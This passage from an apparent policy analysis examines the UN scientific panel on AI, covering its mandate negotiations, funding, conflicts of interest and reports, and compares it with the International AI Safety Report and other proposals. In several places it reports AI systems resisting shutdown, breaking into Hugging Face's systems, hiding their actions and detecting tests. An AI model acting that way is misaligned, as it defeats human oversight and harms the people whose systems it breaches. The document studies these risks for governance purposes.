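The elements paper and the zero draft did not mention military AI. The June and July drafts introduced the subject in three stages. The second revision, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, said that the Compact's commitments concerned "the non-military domain". A version published three weeks later said that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The text of 17 July extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that wording almost unchanged.

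The first version described an earlier agreement, while the last restricts what the experts may do. The documents do not show who asked for this restriction. Several military powers would have had an interest in it, but so would any government that feared a dispute over weapons would prevent the panel from being created. Chatham House describes military AI as already too politicised for progress among all UN members. On that view, the panel could not have been created without excluding military AI.

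The exclusion is difficult to apply because the same AI system can have civilian and military uses. For example, a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software could help a hospital repair its network or an army attack one. The panel can clearly discuss the hospital's use, but a government might complain if it also described what the model means for conflict between states. Because the clause depends on purpose, the panel can argue that it is assessing a general capability and not a military use. Chatham House notes that the treatment of such dual-use technology remains unclear.

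The clause appears in the preamble, which in UN resolutions usually gives background, and not among the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks. Lawyers could therefore debate how strictly it binds the experts. In practice, an interested state can still cite it to argue that a chapter falls outside the panel's remit, and that argument can make authors cautious even if it is wrong or never settled.

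### From early warning to summarising research

The panel's scientific task also narrowed. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the experts scan for future developments, issue early warnings and start "targeted research" on gaps in countries' expertise. The zero draft kept the last task in a weaker form, with the experts carrying out analysis and identifying gaps and "model biases".

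Business groups wanted an even narrower mandate. The ICC, an international business organisation, asked the co-facilitators to make clear that the panel would conduct no new research (ICC, 2025). It proposed that the experts "synthesize, distil and collate" information from other bodies, including the OECD and national AI safety institutes. CCIA also wanted the experts to build on existing research. By May, the panel's task had become "synthesising and analysing existing research". This matches what the business groups had requested, but most assessment bodies work this way, so it does not prove that the groups wrote the clause.

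The word "capabilities", meaning what AI systems can do, also disappeared at about the same time. The zero draft had listed it among the subjects to assess, along with opportunities, risks and impacts, but the later versions leave it out. The panel can still discuss capabilities, since it could hardly estimate the risk of a system without asking what the system can do, but it has no explicit instruction to measure or track them.

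Being limited to existing research matters more for a panel on AI than for one on climate. Many of the measurements that the IPCC uses come from public institutions, while companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI models and decide what to publish. Resolution 79/325 doesn't require any company or state to give the panel data, though the experts can report that evidence is missing, as WHO's group did on the origins of COVID-19.

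The loss of the early-warning task has a similar effect. Chatham House asks whether the new institutions could warn of an approaching AI catastrophe. The panel may publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, without waiting for the annual report. But if the relevant tests are unpublished, a brief that summarises existing research will come too late or contain too little.

### Existing resources and voluntary donations

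The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budget language, this means governments approve no extra money, so staff must be taken from other work. The UN's general shortage of money, which also threatens the panel on nuclear war, can therefore hold back the AI panel without a vote.

To cover the gap, the Assembly encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for instance by paying the travel costs of people from developing countries. Since the third revision, the text has required the UN to make these contributions public. It doesn't limit their size or exclude the companies whose products the panel will assess.

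Chatham House reported that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would apparently act as the panel's secretariat and depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms. If so, the panel would rely for administrative support on an office that governments had refused to entrust with that role. The funding would also be hard to reconcile with the wide agreement that the panel should be independent of those firms. Publishing the donors' names lets outsiders spot a conflict of interest but does not remove it. A government that dislikes a report could use the list of donors to attack the panel's credibility, even if no donor had influenced the report.

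### No rules of procedure

Under the resolution, the panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. Its members can form working groups and consult outsiders informally. The resolution does not specify how they should review drafts, whether all 40 must agree on a finding, how a member can record dissent, or who decides these questions.

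Oweke says governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary settles such matters, but the AI panel's officers have to write and apply the rules themselves. They have to do this with 40 experts who live far apart, meet mainly online and mostly have little experience of the UN.

Letting the experts set the panel's rules of procedure has advantages. The AI negotiators avoided a long dispute, whereas diplomats in Geneva have spent years negotiating similar rules for a biological weapons panel that still does not exist. The experts can also choose rules that suit a fast-moving subject. But governments find it harder to attack rules they have agreed to. When the panel publishes an unwelcome finding, a critic can argue that the experts made up the procedure themselves, and the panel cannot reply that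 the critic's own government approved it.

### A decision at the eighty-second session

The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators proposed that the panel "shall be reviewed" then. Since 24 June 2025 the text has instead provided that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference". The newer wording doesn't oblige the Assembly to act, but it raises the possibility that the panel will not continue in its present form.

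The resolution sets no expiry date, and the first members' terms run until February 2029. The resolution could be read to mean that the panel continues if the Assembly takes no decision. An opponent could argue that, because the panel's continuation is open for decision, it needs a new decision to continue. The Assembly can settle the matter by majority, so no single government can end the panel. Some of the renewal clauses that negotiators have considered for biological weapons might give one government that power.

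Like the United States, the Group of 77 could change the panel. If its 134 members voted together, they would have a two-thirds majority even if all 193 states took part. They could then create the plenary they failed to get in 2025 and give governments the power to guide the experts' work.

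## The UN AI panel's first year: opposition, reports and conflicts of interest

The General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025 without a vote, but it did not appoint the 40 experts until 12 February 2026. By then the United States had decided to object, and it requested a recorded vote on the list of names, which it lost 117 to 2. The panel has since published a preliminary report and a brief on one serious AI incident. Critics have asked how the members reach their conclusions, who pays for the work, and how far the panel relies on evidence from the companies it assesses.

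### The vote on the members

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members took no part. No NATO member besides the United States voted no or abstained, whereas most had abstained in the vote on the nuclear war panel.

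If a majority had rejected the list, the founding resolution would still have stood, but the panel would have had no members and the Secretary-General would have had to propose other names. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The American delegate said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the annual policy dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

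This description of the panel is inaccurate, because the experts cannot regulate anything or even recommend a rule. It makes more sense as a worry about what the panel's work could lead to. A government that wants no international rules on AI has reason to resist a shared account of the dangers, since others will cite it when they propose such rules. The delegate objected only to the panel "as currently constituted", so Washington could still accept a different one.

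Ukraine supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained from the vote on its members because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a possible conflict of interest. Andrei Neznamov is the panel's only Russian member. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against just one.

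Other governments used the meeting to tell the new members what they expected. The EU and 15 other countries asked them to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence. China wanted them to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of states at different stages of development. Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

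### Forty experts and a small secretariat

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, and in April it met in Madrid for three days at Spain's invitation. It held more than 60 online meetings before publishing the preliminary report on 1 July.

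The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its supporting staff at the end of its report. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although governments were earlier reluctant to give it that role. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. These three report to the panel, not the secretariat, on matters of substance, which gives the experts some protection from UN agencies with their own policies.

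The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without donations from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, but it doesn't state how much each gave. The experts are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing on the panel. This saves money and avoids making them dependent on the UN, but nearly all of them therefore need another employer, and some of those employers have a stake in AI.

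### How much agreement a finding needs

The panel has described its standard for including a finding in two different ways. At the launch, Ressa said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds do not "drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The disclaimer in the preliminary report refers only to a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

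The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper that covered the launch, understood Ressa to mean a broad scientific consensus, which is closer to the disclaimer. If a broad consensus was enough, the report may contain findings that some members reject, and readers cannot tell which ones or how many members disagreed. Diplomats in Geneva are arguing over whether broad consensus should be enough for their biological weapons committee.

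In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements even though its task includes documenting them. They asked it to publish a method for weighing evidence, a threshold for consensus and a rule on minority views. They also wanted it to use fixed terms for confidence, as the IPCC already does. Britain had asked for much of this in February.

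The criticism is fair about disagreement among the panel's members, but the panel did record disagreement among other researchers. On jobs, it cited a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It also listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity across the whole economy and the risk that AI will help non-state groups make biological weapons.

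### The preliminary report

Ressa summed up the findings by saying that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. On progress, the panel cited a 2,500-question test that specialists had designed to be too hard for AI. The best AI score on it rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The panel also cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

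The panel found that the AI industry is concentrated. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

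The panel argued that these trends leave governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which they can either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. China's state news agency, Xinhua, featured this argument prominently in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Much of the report is about AI's benefits and the conditions for obtaining them. In one experiment, nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. During practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave only hints did 127 percent better. In a later test without help, the chatbot group did worse than the students who had practised without AI. The tutoring system largely avoided this harm. The panel concluded that the design of a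 teaching tool matters more than access to it.

It also found that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages well. In a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, patients read that they had received intravenous "insecticides", a mistranslation of "antibiotics".

Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and some of it shows signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60 percent, counted from 1940, and explicitly limited to the United States. These discrepancies don't change the argument, but a hostile government could use such slips to question the rest of the report. The panel presented the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the IPCC seeks outside comments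 before it publishes.

### Advice without recommendations

When a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before release, Bengio replied that its role was not to make recommendations, which he said would make the work "very politicized". Ressa thought leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The panel did not keep to this line everywhere. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, called a UN platform for dialogue between companies, governments and scientists a promising option, and suggested that an AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help. The National wrote that the report "urged governments to strengthen international co-operation". The panel also assumed that the UN is the leading forum for global risks of this size, a claim the United States had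 rejected in February. Under line-by-line approval, an American delegate could have insisted on removing that claim.

UN officials went further than the experts. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and warned that they would lose influence if AI advanced without shared rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described its findings as "independently verified" in a UN press release. This was an overstatement, because the panel had reviewed published research without repeating the tests. Such statements make it easier for the US government to argue that the science is a step towards regulation.

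The panel interpreted its mandate cautiously, treating the exclusion of military AI in the resolution's preamble as an explicit limit. It left out autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of chemistry and biology "to the extent that they concern military domain". It still described how AI can find weaknesses in widely used software, although that ability is also useful to armies.

### From New York to Geneva

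The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the launch, so small delegations had little time to study the evidence. Many would also have had to read the full text in a foreign language, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page provided it only in English and French. The executive summary was available in all six official UN languages. The dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions, although Ressa had said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

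Some of the sharpest early criticism appeared on Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy. Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had given most prominence to advanced models and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members study, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities. Their complaint about balance is weaker than their complaint about how priorities were chosen, because the panel gave whole chapters to the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety.

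In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) approved of a passage that blamed harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, but thought the panel's language elsewhere hid the people responsible. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* agreed with the panel about dependence on foreign technology. It doubted that a new AI fund would solve the problem, because a country can pay for its own data centres and still rely on American chips, cloud services and models.

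These critics wanted the panel to go further or explain itself better. None shared the American view that the UN should not assess AI.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, the panel published an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief, which assessed the break-in and what it might mean.

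The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises researchers' long-standing warning that people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions coincided: it has a goal its designers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

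The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind what the systems can do. The more serious one, in the panel's view, was that present training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, stronger security will not be enough, because a more capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

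The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that uncertainty about the future is not evidence that these systems will stay controllable. It separated what the incident had shown from what might follow, which makes the brief harder to dismiss as speculation.

The brief shows that the panel can respond quickly to events, even though it lost the early-warning task in the negotiations. It also took the panel closer to subjects that governments had tried to keep out. The experts suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that UN diplomats associate with war and the Security Council. Washington could object that this strays into military affairs, but the American delegate also listed peace and security first among the work the UN should be doing.

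### Evidence that companies choose to release

The press release says the brief compares the incident with wider research on AI agents that escape their instructions. It names no company as a source of evidence for the panel. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its own investigation, so the panel could draw on both. Both organisations had seen records that outsiders had not, and a panel without its own access to such records has to trust what they chose to publish.

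The experts had described this problem in July. AI developers can see inside their systems and mostly design their own safety tests, while government specialists mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. The panel wrote that without independent testing, confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". One promising method is to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them access. The panel cannot force laboratories to cooperate. Before it began work, a UN official told reporters that it would exchange information with private laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, Citizen Portal reported.

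Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of relying on the kind of evidence it had warned about. The panel's references only partly support this accusation. Its estimate of how fast the software tasks AI can complete are getting longer comes from METR, which does not sell AI models. But the scores on the 2,500-question test come from a ranking published by Scale AI, an AI company.

The charge is strongest for the panel's account of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found many previously unknown flaws in common software. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticizes the panel for relying on Anthropic's own publications and a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had worked with Anthropic. The panel's reference list includes those sources. The blog is wrong that the panel's record stops at Anthropic's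 announcement on 7 April, because the Mozilla post dates from May.

Mozilla counted 423 security bugs fixed in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 20 to 30 in 2025. The panel described this as a rise of 1,000 percent, but by its own figures the rise was at least 1,300 percent. An outside test of the model would have been better evidence, but Anthropic had given only selected partners access to it.

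Governments can also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. They cite the order as an example of arbitrary regulation. It also shows that one state can decide whether researchers elsewhere can study a system, so the United States could weaken an AI assessment without casting a vote.

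### Members' interests and the panel's donors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page states that some members come from the private sector. Company employees know things about advanced AI that few academics can learn. Excluding them would protect the panel's reputation but take away some of its expertise, so it matters a great deal what members disclose and whether they step aside when their employer's interests are at stake.

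Every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise does not cover shares in an AI company or a laboratory's dependence on the company's grants, which can influence an expert without any instructions. Members must also declare their interests, but the preliminary report did not include the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compared practices elsewhere.

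| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database |
| WHO | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
| UN AI panel | Requires declarations, but published none in its preliminary report |

The IPCC keeps declarations of interest private but still has someone check them. Tucker and colleagues recommended both publishing declarations and creating a standing committee, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also wanted donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government's money would be tied to a particular piece of work. They stressed that the missing information was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

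The critics disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider these ties when they judge the article, but outsiders would need the Russian nominee's declaration to judge Ukraine's complaint about him in the same way.

Some interests are already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. LawZero's work becomes more important if current training methods are as dangerous as the September brief suggests. Bengio has held these views for years, so the connection is no sign of bad faith, but it is a reason for other members to check the evidence on training methods with particular care.

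### The Byline Times allegations

Four days after the brief appeared, the British news site Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Ahmed alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

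Someone has a conflict of interest if they might benefit from a particular finding, so acknowledging one is different from admitting that it changed the result. The panel's own documents confirm only part of the allegation, that a private fund helped to pay for the work. Tucker and colleagues describe that fund as rooted in technology wealth. The documents do not show how much the fund gave, on what terms, or whether any member has a financial link to an AI company's backers.

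The panel has been critical of the two companies. It warned against relying on developers' goodwill and concluded that people had overlooked basic security in the OpenAI incident. This is evidence against the claim that donors bought a favourable report. Donors could still have influenced the panel, because some also pay for research on catastrophic risk and might welcome an alarming finding. Publishing the declarations and the donors' terms would let outsiders test both possibilities. Until they are published, a government that dislikes the panel's conclusions can cite the allegation without having to prove it.

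### Preparing for 2027

On 13 October 2026, Bengio was among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems with advanced hacking skills, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted a register of serious incidents and argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. Bengio signed as an individual, and the panel's rules do not prevent members from having opinions. But three weeks earlier he had presented the panel's evidence on a hacking incident, and in July he had said that recommendations would politicise its work. Opponents may not accept that he can keep the two roles separate.

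Guterres has continued to press for rules. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The United States has preferred a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, which it concluded in September.

The UN's finances have improved slightly. The UN used to credit member states with unspent budget money even when it had never received the cash. On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, to return only money that the UN actually has. This reduces one pressure on the regular budget, but it does not give the panel its own income.

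The experts plan further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well existing rules on AI work. They have also said they are ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". If governments can agree on what to ask, this could give developing countries some of the influence over the panel's work that they failed to get in the negotiations. The next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It will be the last report before the session at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues in its present form.

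## The International AI Safety Report and other routes outside the UN

When Yoshua Bengio became co-chair of the UN panel in 2026, he was already running a similar assessment, the International AI Safety Report. It dates from November 2023, almost two years before the General Assembly created the panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations advise on the report, but none approves the text. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, but Bengio still published it.

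### How the Report began

In November 2023 the British government held a two-day summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also announced a "State of the Science" report on those risks. He chose Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to lead it.

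Britain commissioned the report, and other governments joined by nominating an adviser. They did not first have to negotiate terms of reference, as UN members later spent eight months doing for the AI panel. Britain had also chosen the summit's guests, inviting China but not Russia. This made agreement quicker, but most poorer countries had no part in the decision.

### Who controls the text

As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report. A team of writers reviews research on general-purpose AI, systems that can do many different tasks. They describe what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers might reduce those risks, but do not recommend policies. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one member from each participating government or organisation, comments on the drafts, as do companies and campaign groups. A secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute organises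 the work.

An adviser can tell the writers that a passage is wrong or unbalanced but cannot stop them from publishing it. The Report has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The writers can therefore include a finding that a government dislikes, and that government can keep its adviser on the panel without having to defend every sentence.

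Bommasani explains that the writers can also use evidence that has not been peer reviewed. They judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly its authors describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. AI companies often publish results on their own websites, so this flexibility lets the writers use recent evidence. It also gives critics more reason to question the writers' judgement, particularly when the writers rely on a company's account of its own product.

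### The editions and their backers

| Edition | Date | Summit that followed | Experts | Countries and organisations that nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi | More than 100 | More than 30 countries and organisations, without the United States |

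*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) puts the number of countries backing the first full report at 33, which probably includes the three organisations. A government that "backs" an edition has usually just nominated an adviser, not endorsed the findings as governments do when they approve an IPCC summary.

The phrase "evidence dilemma", which the UN panel used in 2026, comes from the first full report, published in 2025. Later that year, Bengio's team decided that annual publication was too slow and added two short "key updates". The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The February 2026 edition warned that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes safety tests before release less reliable.

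Under President Biden, the United States had a Commerce Department official on the advisory panel. The first full report came out nine days after President Trump took office and still listed the country as a participant. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed to *TIME* that the United States had declined to back the new edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not answer the magazine's questions about why. Nine days after the new edition came out, the United States voted against the members of the UN panel.

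China, Britain and the EU stayed, and the American decision did not delay the Report. But the country with the most advanced AI companies had not endorsed the leading summary of AI's risks. The United States had also been able to influence the drafts without supporting the result, much as it had with the 2008 assessment of farming.

### One host, a series of summits and one chair

The Report is hard to block because governments make few decisions about it. They do not vote on its creation, its authors or its wording, and any of them can leave without stopping the work. But it depends heavily on the British government, which pays for the secretariat. If Britain withdrew, the Report would need a new sponsor, and no treaty or resolution obliges another government to take over.

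Britain's priorities have changed since Bletchley. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The institute also needs the cooperation of American companies, which the US government can restrict. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the institute early access to their models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The block affected the institute's testing, not the Report, which relies mainly on published research, but it shows how another government could put pressure on Britain as the Report's host.

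The summits provide a deadline and an audience, but their focus has moved away from the Report's subject. The hosts called the first a "safety" summit, the 2025 Paris meeting an "action" summit and the 2026 New Delhi meeting an "impact" summit. Bommasani compares what two American vice presidents told the summits. Kamala Harris said in 2023 that governments should address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris, two weeks after the first full report appeared, J.D. Vance said he had come not to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity".

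Vance's speech supports the objection that governments can easily ignore experts who have no mandate from states. The Report has a partial mandate, since governments asked for it at Bletchley and still send advisers. But a new administration could disregard it without going back on any wording its predecessor had approved.

Bengio's reputation makes up for some of this weakness. Governments and journalists take the Report seriously partly because he leads it. But he has the final say, so his other commitments matter too. He now helps lead both the Report and the UN panel, so an opponent who damages his reputation could harm both. In November 2026, his non-profit, LawZero, signed a declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models he assesses.

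### An "IPCC for AI"

Proposals for an AI panel modelled on the IPCC are older than the Report. In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for one, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States was the only G7 member that refused to support it, and American officials argued that it might duplicate the OECD's work. In June 2020 the sponsors launched the Global Partnership on AI instead, and the United States joined as a founding member. The partnership's experts worked on projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work, but they did not produce a regular common assessment of the science.

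Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the idea in the *Financial Times* two weeks before the Bletchley summit. They wanted an independent panel of experts to tell governments what AI systems could do and predict what was coming. Like the IPCC, it would stay out of policymaking.

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted an AI panel with the IPCC's authority, but some of that authority comes from governments approving the IPCC's summaries. An AI panel that skipped this step would be faster but easier to ignore, while a few governments could delay one that included it. A panel that followed the IPCC's long reporting cycle would also describe systems that companies had stopped using years earlier.

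### A broad UN report and a narrow risk report

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues tried to avoid this choice in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce one on many AI issues over several years, with member states closely involved. Independent scientists would publish the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues feared that if the UN ran both, the risk report would lose speed, focus and independence.

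Three possible hosts were considered for the risk report. A network of national AI safety institutes would have the right expertise, but China did not belong to it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, includes almost every country but would make the work more political. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation, is more independent but would have to build closer ties with governments. At the end of 2026, Britain was still the host.

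Pouget and colleagues also advised against a purely scientific process at the UN. They thought it might weaken the treatment of risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. A year later the General Assembly set up an AI panel close to what they had warned against. The panel covers more subjects than the Report, including schools and languages, but no institution produces the slower report, written with governments, that Pouget and colleagues wanted.

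Their plan answers the objection about mandates well, because the UN report would provide political weight and could draw on the faster report. The UN panel already cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, which makes the evidence harder to dismiss as the work of one host country. But governments have not approved the UN panel's text either, so its citations commit them to very little.

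### Consensus at a research conference

Researchers produce plenty of evidence about AI, and Bommasani considers the Report the best available summary of it, but he thinks nobody has an established method for working out what AI scientists agree on. He does not want the Report's team to take this on, because writing the Report already occupies more than 100 people for many months.

Bommasani would give the task to NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. The conference already runs much of its peer review online, so people who could not get visas might still take part. He would copy the IPCC's methods for reaching conclusions and recording disagreement. He warns that several groups trying to form a consensus at once could split the field.

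NeurIPS has even less of a mandate than the Report, because no government would have asked for its conclusions or nominated anyone. Its strength would be the number of researchers involved. A minister can call 100 experts hand-picked, but would find it harder to say that about a process open to thousands. No state could veto the result, although the country hosting the conference could refuse visas.

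The AI industry is a bigger problem than any government here. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends on the industry for much of its funding and that companies have a clear interest in AI policy. He believes the conference could manage this the way it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison isn't very convincing, because organisers can send a paper to a different reviewer, but a large share of the people forming a consensus on AI regulation would work for companies that the regulation might affect.

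Wide participation would also not remove real disagreements. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio and Hinton signed the October 2026 letter calling for an international body to oversee containment. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. A conference could record this disagreement accurately, but a government that wanted to do nothing could then cite the disagreement as a reason.

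### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, in New York, where leaders had gathered for the General Assembly. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

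They called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise. Finally, they asked UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

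dpa-AFX reported 22 signatory countries, but the original list has 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, so another may have joined.

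The leaders promised only to "explore creating" an institution, which is a weaker commitment than the one members of the Biological Weapons Convention made about a science mechanism in 2022. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds. The signatories also did not ask companies to slow down. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

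An institution that sets standards and enables verification would do more than assess. It would need scientists to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, and researchers are far from agreeing on how to do that. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed first filter models by the amount of computation used in training, with proposed limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 10,000-fold difference. These limits do not measure what a model can do. Tests of capability are also unreliable, since a small change in the wording of a question can alter the result, and the UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

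Governments don't have to act on Bengio's Report. If a finding that a model had crossed a threshold automatically led to a meeting of states, a government that wanted to protect its companies would also have a stronger reason to dispute the measurement or withhold access to the model.

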